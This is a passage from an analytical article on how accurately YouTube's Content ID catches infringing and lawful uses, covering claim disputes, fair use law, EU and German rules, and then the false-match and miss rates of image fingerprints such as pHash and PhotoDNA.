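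Small labels often lack references because YouTube reserves Content ID for owners with "the most complex copyright management needs". YouTube's 2025 figures, cited by Arnórsson and colleagues, show that 7,626 organisations had access and 4,454 of them used it. In *2nd Round Comments to the U.S. Copyright Office for Section 512 Study* (2017), the musician Schneider objected that this policy kept out the vast majority of copyright owners. Any owner can ask YouTube to take down a particular video, but earns no advertising money by doing so.

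Musicians usually get their tracks into Content ID through a music distributor that has access. DistroKid charges $4.95 a year for each single and keeps 20% of the Content ID revenue it collects, while CD Baby charges no enrolment fee but keeps 30%. Enrolling a track that earns almost nothing may not be worth the trouble. Several distributors belong to the major labels, which helps explain why Content ID names the three majors in 36% of the claims on commercial tracks, although their own releases account for under 15%.

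Some owners of unflagged tracks may never have heard of Content ID, and others may be happy to let people use their music. Arnórsson and colleagues can't see owners' intentions, so they don't attribute the whole gap to exclusion. At the 2025 conference, Tushnet suggested that some of the apparent small labels might be fronts for music that Spotify owns and uses to fill playlists, which it would have little reason to look for on YouTube. The 45% is therefore the share of the sampled music that Content ID leaves unclaimed, and the share that owners would have liked to claim is lower by an unknown amount.

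### Who claimed the free recordings?

The 45% rate of wrongful flags applies to well-known classical works in freely licensed recordings. It is not the share of all Content ID claims that are wrong, because the researchers chose the mix of free and protected tracks to upload. It is also not the chance that an ordinary innocent video gets a claim, because innocent videos include those without music, which contain little that Content ID could wrongly match to a song.

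In their 2025 abstract, Bechtold and colleagues attribute the wrongful flags to "copyright trolls". The draft's figures support only a weaker version of this. The most frequent claimant, LatinAutorPerf, appears in 81 of the 417 claims (19%), and Universal's publishing arm is second with 40, but the claims name at least 77 claimants in all.

Arnórsson and colleagues write that LatinAutorPerf systematically asserts rights in compositions it neither owns nor represents. In one case, the data behind a claim credited a work by Haydn, who wrote it more than 200 years ago, to Bartók, who died in 1945. The team consider this consistent with fraud and also point to complaints that other uploaders have posted online. Careless record-keeping could produce similar errors, though, and an audit of this kind can't establish intent. (A member of the conference audience objected to the word "troll" as well,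 since a troll over-enforces rights it really has.)

Poor data were common in any case. The team found that in 78 of the 122 Melody ID claims (64%), the composition details did not describe the same work as the title of the reference recording. Even among the 109 claims that had found the right composition, 71 had inconsistent details. Money from such a claim could go to the wrong publisher even if the composition were still in copyright.

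The claimants chose to run advertisements in 96% of these cases and to block the video in fewer than 3%. This makes each error less harmful, but it may also leave more errors uncorrected, because an uploader who loses only some advertising revenue has less reason to complain.

The audit also reveals a trade-off that changing the matching threshold cannot resolve. If YouTube let more small owners add references, it would find more of their music, but more people could also claim works they don't own. Arnórsson and colleagues suggest letting small owners use Content ID to find copies and receive reports, but requiring stronger proof of ownership before they can block videos or collect money. They do not say who should pay for the extra checks.

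### Claims that ignore national copyright terms

Music can be out of copyright in one country and still protected in another. In the EU, copyright in a composition lasts until 70 years after the composer's death. In the United States, copyright in older compositions generally lasts 95 years from publication. All of Shostakovich's music therefore remains in copyright in the EU until 2045. In the US, his First Symphony, published in 1927, is already out of copyright, but his Fifth, published in 1939, is still protected. Content ID lets owners limit a claim to certain countries, so a correct claim on the First Symphony would exclude the US.

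The team tested this with 630 compositions by 22 composers, all in copyright in the EU, and examined 1,696 pairs of a composition and a database entry that claimed it. Where the composition was free in the US, 49% of the claims covered the US anyway. Where it was still in copyright there, 62% did. (The other 38% are not necessarily mistakes, since another publisher may hold the American rights.)

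This small difference shrinks from 13–17 percentage points to 6–9 when the team compares works by the same composer. Rights holders apparently set the countries once for a whole composer or catalogue, without checking each work. The 49% is a share of claims, and the sample leaves out works that drew no melody claim, so it isn't the chance that a particular free work will be claimed in the US. Tushnet's notes on the 2025 talk give a different figure, 60%.

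Establishing whether an old composition is still under copyright in the United States can require a lawyer, who may need to know where it was first published, whether it bore a copyright notice and whether anyone renewed the registration. The team approximated the answer in three ways, using publication dates from the International Music Score Library Project (an online archive of scores), the archive's notes on copyright in different countries, and GPT-5 with web search, which cost less than 50 cents per composition. Of the 626 compositions for which at least two methods gave an answer, only 25 had conflicting answers. The methods were not fully independent, however, because the team's instructions to GPT-5 recommended a page from the same archive, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are correct. Still, YouTube could probably afford a rough check of this kind when an owner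 registers a composition.

### The industry's estimates and YouTube's answer

Record companies had complained about misses long before the audit. In 2016, Frances Moore, the head of their trade body IFPI, said record companies and publishers estimated that Content ID failed to identify 20% to 40% of their recordings (Music Business Worldwide, *YouTube’s Content ID fails to spot 20%-40% of music recordings*). Universal's publishing arm put the figure at up to 40% for its compositions (Music 3.0, *Major Labels Say That Content ID Not Effective Enough*). Neither report explains how the companies arrived at their figures. The labels also had a reason to stress Content ID's failures, because they were about to renegotiate their contracts with YouTube.

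The two estimates also concern different tasks. A recording can be hard to recognise if it plays quietly behind speech, and publishers also need to find covers and live performances. *Content ID as a Solution to Address the Value Gap* (Darias de las Heras, 2018) quotes Coco Carmona, a former head of the music publishers' international confederation, who thought that if ten people uploaded their own versions of a song, Content ID would probably identify six at most. This is compatible with the audit's finding that about 10% of major-label tracks went unflagged, because the audit used clean excerpts with nothing playing over them.

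YouTube's reply included a much higher figure, which Music 3.0 reported as a claim that Content ID succeeds 99.5% of the time. The figure is the share of copyright claims on sound recordings that Content ID made automatically, so, as Darias de las Heras points out, it does not measure how well the system recognises music. Suppose 1,000 videos contain a label's song, Content ID claims 597 of them, and the label claims three more by hand. Content ID made 99.5% of the claims, even though it missed 403 of the videos.

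YouTube still publishes the share of claims that are automated. For the second half of 2023, Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* lists about 1,008 million automatic claims and 3.7 million manual ones, so 99.63% were automatic. The manual claims show that Content ID missed millions of uses that somebody later found, but they give only a lower limit on its total misses.

The same kind of mismatch arose with films. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* describes a search that found unauthorised clips with more than 250 million views in total. More than 200,000 people had watched a pirated copy of Disney's new *Lilo & Stitch*. A YouTube spokesman answered that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion videos in the past year. Both statements can be true, but neither gives a miss rate, because calculating one requires the total number of infringing videos.

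Google says Content ID misses some videos because uploaders try to evade it by shifting the pitch of the sound, mirroring the picture, changing its colours or putting a frame around it, and others because they use too short a part of a work. Neither reason explains most of the misses in the audit, where the team played 30 seconds of each commercial track without altering it. Google's reasons explain why Content ID might fail to recognise a work in its database, but they leave out works that are missing from the database.

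Google also says it doesn't make Content ID match more loosely because the system, in looking for altered copies, "cannot extrapolate so far" that it begins to match works that are merely similar. This already seems to happen with classical music, where Content ID often can't tell a museum's recording of a Bach suite from a label's similar recording.

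## How often do copyright filters block lawful uses?

Nobody knows how often copyright filters block lawful uses. The outside audit of Content ID measured wrongful claims on music that anyone may use, but it did not test quotation, criticism, parody or other uses of copyrighted works that the law permits. The closest measure is YouTube's count of disputes. In 2025, about one claim in 290 ended with the claimant withdrawing or failing to answer. The true share of mistaken claims could be somewhat lower than that or many times higher.

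### What YouTube counts

YouTube processed 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, an account of YouTube's transparency report. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of these disputes. Uploaders who lost and then appealed won 75% of the time. In over 90% of all claims, the rights holder chose to leave the video up and earn money from it.

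Multiplying the disputes by the success rate gives about 8.7 million claims that claimants withdrew or let lapse, or 0.35% of all claims. Successful appeals probably add a few hundred thousand more.

The claimant, rather than a neutral party, reviews the dispute first and has 30 days to release or reinstate the claim. If it does nothing, the claim lapses and YouTube counts the dispute as resolved in the uploader's favor. If it reinstates the claim, the uploader can appeal. The claimant then has seven days to release the claim or file a copyright removal request, a legal notice that takes the video down and puts a "strike" on the uploader's account. An uploader who gets enough strikes loses the channel. The uploader can answer the notice with a counter notification. If YouTube accepts it, YouTube restores the video unless the claimant shows within ten business days that it has gone to court.

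Google published the numbers for each stage in the second half of 2023:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 1,016,137,305 |
| Disputes | 4,180,335 |
| Disputes that ended in release or lapse | 2,775,188 |
| Appeals, including 94,343 that skipped the dispute stage | 179,008 |
| Appeals that ended in release or lapse | 97,175 |
| Appeals that the uploader cancelled, or where the video was deleted | 68,347 |
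| Appeals that ended in removal of the video | 13,486 |
| Counter notifications after removal | 2,996 |

Almost none of these cases reach court. In 2025, 10,698 of 2.5 billion claims reached the final stage, where the rights holder must sue or let the video be restored, and fewer than 1% of those (at most 106) led to a lawsuit.

### Why 0.35% is not an error rate

In the first half of 2021, the period covered by the first set of figures, uploaders disputed 3.7 million claims and won 60% of the disputes. Paul Keller, a copyright policy specialist, concluded in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report: Overblocking is real* (2021) that Content ID had generated at least 2.2 million unjustified actions in those six months. He added that the real number was probably much higher, because research on takedown systems suggests that few people with a valid complaint make one. The same reasoning would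 give at least 8.7 million unjustified actions for 2025.

I think "at least" is too strong, though.

Some of these claims were probably valid, because a claim also lapses when the copyright owner doesn't respond. The owner may have missed the message or decided that a few cents of advertising revenue were not worth the trouble. Google does not separate lapsed claims from deliberate releases. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube's Copyright Transparency Report* also doubts that a claim lapsing after 30 days should count as a result "in favor" of the uploader.

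Other mistaken claims never enter the count. Someone who earns nothing from a holiday video may not care that a record company now earns advertising money from it. Others cut out the music. *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims* (Rijo, 2026) reports that uploaders outside the European Economic Area can now replace a claimed song with an AI-generated instrumental, which clears the claim without a dispute even if the claim was wrong. Claimants can also reject a justified dispute, and in late 2023 uploaders appealed only 6% of rejections.

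A simple formula shows how much these unknowns matter. Let S be the share of all claims that end in release or lapse after a dispute, g the share of those that really were wrong, and c the share of all wrong claims that end this way. The share of claims that are wrong is then

e = S × g / c.

For 2025, S is 0.35%. The values of g and c below are guesses, because nobody has measured either.

| Released claims that were wrong (g) | Wrong claims that end in release (c) | All claims that were wrong (e) |
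|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0.17% |
| 100% | 100% | 0.35% |
| 80% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2% | 14% |

Even a reliable estimate of the error rate e would combine false matches, bad ownership data and lawful uses. To separate them, YouTube could draw claims at random and have copyright lawyers examine each one. If the error rate were around 1%, about 9,500 claims would be enough to estimate it to within 0.2 percentage points.

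YouTube and its critics disagree mainly about how often uploaders dispute mistaken claims. Google argues that disputes are rare and that its process "provides real recourse". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, answers that many uploaders are too afraid to use the process, because a dispute could lead to a removal request, a strike and eventually the loss of the channel they earn a living from. One music reviewer told the group that he accepts every claim and loses most or all of the direct income from his videos, because disputing them would take months.

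The evidence for this fear comes from interviews by an advocacy group, so it can't show how common the fear is. Google's figures give it some support. Only 16% of the appeals that failed in late 2023 ended with the video being taken down through a removal request. In the other 84%, the uploader cancelled the appeal or the video was deleted. Some of these uploaders had presumably realised that they were wrong, while others may have had a good case but not wanted to risk a strike. Only about 0.3% of all challenges ended in removal after an appeal, but that figure includes the many disputes that claimants dropped at once, so it is a poor measure of the risk of challenging a determined claimant.

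### The Shokin case

In October 2026 the musician Samantha Shokin found that her 50-second recording of "Bre Petrunko", a Bulgarian folk song, had disappeared from YouTube. It had been there for four years and had about 125,000 views. *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) reports that a company called Media Nov Records had claimed copyright in the recording. Corporate records showed that the company was only a year old.

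The details of the case point to a removal request rather than a Content ID claim, although Gault describes it as an abuse of YouTube's automated copyright detectors. Shokin received a copyright strike, which a Content ID claim does not cause. She responded with two counter notifications, which are the way to answer a removal request, according to YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification*. TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026) reports that Media Nov later withdrew what it called its removal request.

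A fingerprint may still have led Media Nov to the video. A sample company had sold Shokin's voice to DJs without her knowledge, and dozens of tracks contained it. If one of those tracks was in Media Nov's catalogue, a search for copies could have found her original. In that case, the match would have been correct even though the conclusion about ownership was wrong. This is only a guess, because Media Nov did not answer when reporters asked which of its works had prompted the complaint.

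YouTube rejected both counter notifications, saying it was unclear whether Shokin had a valid reason to file them. Such rejections are common. In late 2023, YouTube passed only 21% of counter notifications on to the claimant. Media Nov backed down after Gault's publication, 404 Media, contacted it, and the video returned about a day later. The company still says it has rights in the "musical content", and has mentioned an arrangement by the composer Philip Koutev. An arrangement of a traditional song can have its own copyright, but owning that copyright would not make Media Nov the owner of Shokin's recording.

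Anyone can file a removal request through YouTube's public web form. YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of the requests filed this way in 2025 to be likely false assertions of ownership, over ten times the rate for YouTube's other removal tools. Only approved rights holders can use Content ID, which keeps out many such claimants, but a single bad reference file in that system can affect thousands of videos. In an example Google gives, a news channel submitted NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover, and Content ID then made claims against everyone else who had used the footage, including NASA.

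### What a fingerprint can measure of fair use

Dated files and contracts can usually show who made a recording. Fair use is harder to establish because it depends on a judgement about how somebody used the work. The US Copyright Act lists four factors for courts to consider. For example, the same 30 seconds of a three-minute pop song might appear in two videos. In one, a music teacher stops to explain the chords. In the other, a carmaker uses the song in an advertisement without a licence.

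The first fair use factor, the purpose and character of the use, favours the teacher. But the song's fingerprint is the same in both videos. YouTube may know from the account or the rest of the video which one is an advertisement, but a commercial use can also be fair.

Courts also consider the nature of the original work and generally protect creative works more strongly than factual ones. A reference database could store a label for each entry, such as "pop song" or "news footage", but someone would have to supply it.

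Fingerprints are most useful for the third factor, the amount and substantiality of the part used. Software can calculate that each video contains 30 of the song's 180 seconds, or 17%. But this percentage doesn't show whether the excerpt includes the song's memorable chorus, which could make even a short excerpt substantial.

The last factor is the effect on the market for the original. The carmaker has avoided a licence fee that advertisers normally pay, while few people would watch the teacher's video instead of listening to the song. A long, uninterrupted match may suggest that a video replaces the original, but the fingerprint contains no information about lost sales or licences.

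If the teacher's use is lawful and the carmaker's is not, no match threshold can block the carmaker's video and allow the teacher's. A 20-second minimum flags both videos, and a 40-second minimum flags neither. A better fingerprint would not help, because the two excerpts are identical. A minimum length can still reduce over-blocking on average, because a complete film is much less likely to be a fair use than ten seconds of it.

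Software that examined the whole video could take the teacher's explanation into account. But it would be a classifier, so its developers would need examples correctly labelled as fair or unfair. Few disputes reach court, so most labels would have to come from people whose opinions a judge might not share.

### Lenz v. Universal

The best-known American case on this problem began with a human reviewer. In February 2007 Stephanie Lenz uploaded a 29-second video of her two young children dancing in the kitchen to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". An assistant in Universal's legal department was searching YouTube every day for videos in which a Prince song was recognisable and either filled a significant part of the video or was its focus. He left out videos with a second or less of a song, or with too much noise for anyone to reasonably recognise it. Lenz's video met his criteria, and Universal put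 it on a list of more than 200 that it asked YouTube to remove. The video was offline for about six weeks.

Much like a fingerprint filter, Universal considered whether the song was recognisable and whether there was enough of it. Lenz sued, arguing that Universal had falsely stated a good-faith belief that her use was unlawful. In *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a removal notice. Universal had argued that owners need not consider it in advance because fair use merely excuses an infringement, but the court answered that a fair use is not an infringement at all.

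To meet this duty, an owner needs only a sincere belief that the use is not fair. The court said it could not dispute such a belief even if it would have reached the opposite conclusion. It left a jury to decide whether Universal's review was enough to form one. Judge Milan Smith, dissenting in part, thought it clearly was not. He wrote that Universal had looked for "significant use" and had not considered the purpose of the video, whether it was commercial or how it would affect the market for the song. The appeals court did not decide whether the video itself was a fair use.

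The ruling also left open whether copyright holders can use software to consider fair use. The court's first opinion, in 2015, had said that computer algorithms appeared to be a "valid and good faith middle ground" for handling large volumes of material. Fish & Richardson's *Ninth Circuit issues amended opinion* points out that the court dropped that remark in 2016, along with a statement that the consideration of fair use "need not be searching or intensive". The ruling concerns removal notices under the statute, so it does not directly cover Content ID, a separate procedure that YouTube designed and that accounts for more than 99% of copyright actions on the site.

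### Article 17 and the Polish challenge

European copyright law lists the purposes for which people may use a work without permission, including quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche, and has no general fair use test. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms liable for their users' uploads unless, among other things, they make best efforts to keep out works that rights holders have identified. Article 17(7) adds that these efforts must not prevent users from posting material that doesn't infringe copyright, and requires every member state to let users rely on the purposes listed above.

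Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) to strike down the blocking duties in Article 17, arguing that platforms could meet them only with automatic filters, which would block lawful speech before anyone saw it. In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the judges upheld the article but accepted much of the argument. They found that no valid alternative to automatic recognition and filtering tools seemed to exist at the time, as The IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022) notes. They also repeated an earlier ruling that a filter which might not "distinguish adequately" between lawful and unlawful material is incompatible with freedom of expression. They added that whether an upload is lawful can depend on exceptions that differ between member states.

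Taken literally, the two findings are hard to reconcile, because platforms need filters and every known filter sometimes blocks lawful material. The CJEU resolved this by limiting what platforms have to block. They need not block an upload if they would have to assess the content independently to find it unlawful. A complete copy of a new film is easy to judge without such an assessment, unlike a parody that uses two minutes of the film. In effect, the ruling favours precision over recall at upload and leaves rights holders to report many of the harder cases afterwards. It does not set an adequate error rate.

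### Germany's 15-second rule

Germany tried to turn this principle into numbers that a machine can check. Under a law in force since August 2021, some uploads count as "presumably authorised", and the platform must normally leave them up until it has dealt with any complaint from the rights holder. The upload must use less than half of the other person's work, combine it with other material, and either be a minor use or carry the uploader's statement that the use is lawful. (Pictures are an exception to the half-work limit.) The European Composer and Songwriter Alliance (ECSA) lists the limits for a minor use:

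- 15 seconds of a film or of a soundtrack
- 160 characters of a text
- 125 kilobytes of a photograph or graphic

The use must also be non-commercial or bring in only insignificant income. Platforms still owe payment for these minor uses.

Platforms can check these limits, since a fingerprint system can measure 15 seconds of matching sound and a platform knows roughly what a video earns, but the limits don't follow the boundary between lawful and unlawful uses. Someone who posts the decisive 12 seconds of a comedian's new routine with a few comments may get protection automatically, while a critic who analyses 40 seconds of a film has to declare her use to get the same protection, even though she may be quoting the film lawfully. The limit for pictures is odder still because it is based on file size, which depends on compression. A 500-kilobyte photograph is over the limit but may fit under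 it if saved at a lower quality.

These mistakes matter less than they would in an ordinary filter, because the limits only determine whether a clip stays online during a dispute. A rights holder can still complain about the 12-second clip and have it taken down if the use is unlawful. Under the German rule, a short clip normally stays online while the platform considers the complaint, whereas under Content ID, a blocked video normally stays blocked while the claimant considers the dispute. Keller hoped in 2021 that YouTube's later figures would show the effect of such rules and asked for a breakdown by country, but the worldwide totals can't show it.

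### The case for filters

Rights holders' strongest practical argument for automatic matching is the amount of material. Spending one minute on each of the 2.5 billion claims Content ID made in 2025 would take about 21,000 full-time employees, and a minute is hardly enough to assess fair use. Without automatic matching, owners would have to search by hand, as Universal's assistant did, and small companies could not afford to. Record companies have long complained about what Content ID misses, and a more cautious filter would probably miss more.

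Content ID also lets owners earn advertising revenue from unauthorised uploads instead of removing them. Owners had received more than $12 billion this way by the end of 2024. Without this option, they would have more reason to take uploads down.

In 2025, uploaders contested 9.9% of removals requested through the web form and 0.51% of Content ID claims. The lower rate for Content ID also seems to favour automation, but much of the gap may be unrelated to accuracy, because someone who has lost a whole video has more reason to object than someone who has lost some advertising income.

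Rights holders can also argue that it is reasonable to expect an uploader to raise fair use first, because in American courts the person who relies on fair use has to prove it. But a court considers that defence only after the owner has sued, and the owner must also prove ownership and copying. A Content ID claim can block a video or divert its income before the owner has proved either.

In a 2020 report on takedown rules, the US Copyright Office concluded that the balance Congress had intended between platforms and copyright owners had tipped against the owners. But it did not recommend requiring platforms to filter out every further copy of a work once its owner has reported it. It advised Congress to consider such a requirement only after much more study, including of its effects outside copyright.

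## How accurate are image fingerprints at web scale?

Developers who collect images for training AI models use fingerprints to remove repeated pictures and known illegal ones. The error rate depends heavily on what the pictures show. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested two fingerprints that Microsoft and Apple built to find images of child sexual abuse. Both made false matches among 202,599 photographs of faces, but neither made any among the same number of pictures without people. They also missed between 18% and 65% of the near-duplicates of the face photographs.

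### How pHash turns a photograph into 64 bits

One of the most popular image fingerprints is pHash, which is free to use. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, used it to clean a large training set and describe how it works. The software turns a photograph grey and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels. It then applies a cosine transform, which rewrites the picture as a sum of wave patterns. If I(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel in column x and row y, the strength of each pattern is, apart from a scaling factor,

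C(u, v) = Σₓ Σᵧ I(x, y) cos[(2x + 1)uπ/64] cos[(2y + 1)vπ/64].

Here x and y run from 0 to 31, and u and v are the numbers of half-waves across and down the picture. For example, C(0, 1) is large if the top of the picture is much brighter than the bottom. Patterns with high u or v describe fine detail, such as hair or grass. The software keeps only the 64 patterns in which u and v are both 7 or less. It finds the median of their strengths, then writes 1 for each pattern whose strength is above the median and 0 for the rest.

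The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of bits in which they differ. Like Ofcom's five-by-five grid, pHash handles compression well but records little more than the broad layout of light and dark.

### How PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash differ

Facebook's PDQ also uses a cosine transform, but it shrinks the picture differently and produces 256 bits.

PhotoDNA measures edges instead. Microsoft has not published the algorithm, but *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) reconstructs how it probably works. The software shrinks the greyscale image to 26 by 26 pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping squares. For each square, it adds up the rises and falls in brightness separately, both horizontally and vertically. This gives four numbers per square, each from 0 to 255, and 144 numbers in all (1,152 bits). Researchers usually measure the distance between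 two codes a and b as √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)². The PhotoDNA thresholds below, such as 150 and 175, refer to this distance.

NeuralHash, which Apple presented in 2021, uses a neural network to produce a 96-bit fingerprint of each image. Apple planned to use it to check photographs being uploaded to iCloud, but withdrew the plan after strong criticism. The software is still on Apple's devices.

### Earlier tests

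McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, tested pHash, PDQ and NeuralHash on a million photographs from Flickr. They compared the fingerprints of about 50 million random pairs. They also altered 250,000 of the photographs in several ways and measured how far each altered copy's fingerprint was from the original's. The table gives the average share of bits that differed.

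| Comparison | pHash | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly compressed copy | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Copy with a watermark | 12% | 10% | 6% |
| Copy with 5% cut off each edge | 17% | 33% | 6% |
| Copy with a black border | 27% | 39% | 8% |
| Mirror image | 49% | 50% | 28% |
| Unrelated photograph | 49% | 50% | 50% |

All three fingerprints work well on compressed copies. For pHash and PDQ, however, a mirror image is about as far from its original as an unrelated photograph is. The average cropped copy differed from its original in 11 of pHash's 64 bits, while the closest random pair of photographs differed in only 6. A threshold loose enough to catch most of the cropped copies would therefore also match some unrelated photographs. For PDQ, the average cropped copy was 83 bits from its original, far beyond the suggested threshold of 30.

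McKeown and Buchanan could not get PhotoDNA, whose distribution Microsoft controls. Steinebach tested it on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses and found no false matches at thresholds up to 200. At a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA matched almost 99% of the compressed copies but only 16% of the copies cropped by nine rows and nine columns of pixels, although the photographs were 400 pixels long. In a second collection, with somewhat larger photographs, it matched 87% of the copies with the same crop at that threshold.

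Steinebach also compared 600 photographs with a collection of 160,000. The closest pair was a colour and a black-and-white version of the same photograph, and the next closest pair was 221 apart. He recommended a threshold between 150 and 175, but warned that his tests were tiny compared with practical use and that a service checking billions of images might need a lower one.

### The test on 202,599 faces

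Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel made many more comparisons, about 20.5 billion. They compared every pair of photographs among 202,599 from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces. They ran PhotoDNA from leaked code and extracted NeuralHash from an iPhone. They also made blurred versions of the photographs, because people who share abuse images often blur faces to hide an abuser's identity.

| Fingerprint and pictures | False matches | Near-duplicates missed |
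|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA, threshold 150, unblurred | 1 | 24.1% |
| PhotoDNA, threshold 175, unblurred | 32 | 17.8% |
| NeuralHash, unblurred | 12 | 64.7% |
| NeuralHash, only the face blurred | 6 | 77.3% |
| NeuralHash, whole picture heavily blurred | 270 | 47.3% |

(The counts in the paper imply slightly higher miss rates, such as 66.3% instead of 64.7%, but this makes no difference to the argument.)

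The 32 false matches fall within the range that Steinebach recommended. His tests were too small to be likely to find such matches. At a rate of 32 in 20.5 billion pairs, his larger test, with about 96 million pairs, had only about a one-in-seven chance of producing one.

Apple reproduced the NeuralHash results, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel write that the PhotoDNA results are accurate for the version now in use. Microsoft has not disclosed which threshold it applies, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table is closest to its practice. None of these figures covers pictures deliberately altered to avoid a match or cause a false one.

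### Why similar-looking pictures collide more often

A fingerprint bit separates pictures best if it is 1 for half of them. If it is 1 with probability p, two unrelated pictures agree on it with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 50% for p = 0.5 and 68% for p = 0.8. With 20 independent bits, moving p from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the chance that the pictures agree on all of them from about one in a million to one in 2,200.

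Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured how often each of NeuralHash's 96 bits is 1, using 30,000 pictures of faces and 30,000 pictures without people. For pictures without people, every bit was 1 between 35% and 65% of the time. For faces, 30 bits fell outside that range, presumably because most portraits share the same layout, like the passport photographs that Dalins and colleagues mention.

McKeown and Buchanan produced the effect artificially by putting the same black border around unrelated photographs. On average, the share of bits that differed between two photographs' pHash codes fell from 49% to 43%.

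But uneven bits explain only a small part of the collisions. If the 96 bits were independent and as uneven as they are for faces, one would expect the first collision after hashing about 12 trillion faces, but it came after about 70,000. The bits must therefore depend strongly on one another, as those of the Philips music fingerprint do. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that the 96 bits protect against chance matches between faces only about as well as 31 independent bits would. PhotoDNA, which has 1,152 bits but also accepts codes that are merely close, is equivalent to 34 independent bits at a threshold of 150 and 29 at 175.

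Tests on CelebA may overstate the problem. The dataset consists mostly of frontal portraits, and more than 70% of the people in it are white, so its pictures are probably more alike than randomly chosen web photos of people. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that hold real abuse images to help with a test, but none had agreed by the time they submitted the paper.

### What counted as a miss

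The miss rates depend on what Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted as a near-duplicate. They found at least 4,629 images in CelebA that they thought a fingerprint should match to another image in the set. Some were identical copies and some had a different colour filter, but others were separate photographs of the same person in almost the same pose. They do not report how many images were in each group.

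If only copies of the same photograph counted as correct matches, the miss rate might fall, because the similar poses that PhotoDNA failed to match would no longer be misses. But the similar poses that it did match would become false matches, so there could be many more than 32 false matches.

The miss rate also depends on how the copies were changed. At a threshold of 150, Steinebach's miss rate ranged from about 1% for compressed copies to 100% for copies that had lost 19 rows and columns. The 24.1% figure is therefore hard to apply to a collection with a different mix of changes.

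For NeuralHash, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted only exact matches, in which all 96 bits are the same, and this is a strict test. In McKeown and Buchanan's experiment, strong compression changed less than one bit on average, yet only 49% of the compressed copies kept the same code. Cropping changed about six bits, and only 1% of copies kept the same code. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, Apple's documents suggest that its system would also have accepted codes that were close but not identical. That would have reduced the 64.7% miss rate and increased the number of false matches, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel did not measure by how much.

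### One in 50 billion of what?

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023) puts PhotoDNA's false-positive rate at no more than "1 in 50 billion, based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, who quote this passage, trace the figure to testimony to the US Congress by Farid (2019), who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft. They object that the testimony does not explain how the figure was obtained.

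The same number had been a target in 2008, when Microsoft, Farid and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation that collects reports of abuse images, set requirements for any detection technology. It had to analyse an image in under two milliseconds, recognise at least 99% of illegal images and misclassify no more than one image in 50 billion. When the interviewer on the SafeToNet Foundation's *Safeguarding Podcast* (2021) said that these terms were "set up to fail", Farid agreed that any one of them would have been impossible with the technology of the time, "and even today", but added that they addressed the wrong problem.

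Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that PhotoDNA misses the target by many orders of magnitude. However, their false-positive rate is the share of images that falsely match at least one other image in the collection. At a threshold of 150, this is 2 of 202,599 images, or 0.001%. The official figure could instead be a rate per comparison of two images, or per image checked against a service's whole list of known illegal images. The table converts the results for faces into both rates. The second row assumes a list of 300,000 images, the number Steinebach cites for the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity.

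| What the rate counts | Threshold 150 | Threshold 175 |
|---|---|---|
| False matches per comparison | 1 in 20.5 billion | 1 in 641 million |
| False matches per image checked against 300,000 others | 1 in 68,000 | 1 in 2,100 |

If "1 in 50 billion" means per comparison, PhotoDNA comes close to it at a threshold of 150. A fingerprint that exactly met the target would average 0.4 false matches in 20.5 billion comparisons and have a one-in-three chance of producing at least one, so the single false match at 150 is weak evidence that PhotoDNA falls short. At 175, it produced 32 false matches, about 80 times as many as the target allows and too many to attribute to chance.

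The 2008 requirement refers to misclassifying "an image", which seems to mean a rate per image checked rather than per comparison. If so, PhotoDNA's error rate is more than 700,000 times too high even at the stricter threshold, if the images and the list consist of faces like those in CelebA. For pictures without people, the test is too small to settle whether PhotoDNA meets the requirement. It found no false matches in 20.5 billion comparisons, which suggests a rate below about one in 7 billion per comparison, but it can't show whether the rate is as low as one in 50 billion.

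Other published figures have different denominators again. Apple promised that its system's chance of wrongly flagging a given account would be less than one in a trillion per year. Its engineers said the system would flag an account only after about 30 images matched, so false matches between single images don't directly test that promise. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also compare their results with a false-positive rate of 0.12% that Meta reported for 2024 after appeals. A rate counted after appeals presumably describes the material Meta had flagged. Most of the images Meta checks are never flagged, so the rate's similarity to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's percentages is probably a coincidence.

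Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's own measure is the most useful for removing duplicates from a training set, because that task also involves comparing every image with every other. They estimate that in a collection of 100 million faces, the share of images with a false match would reach 0.5% at a threshold of 150 and 16% at 175. A developer who kept one image from each false match and deleted the other would lose roughly 8% of the faces at a threshold of 175.

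### MONET's unrelated pictures one bit apart

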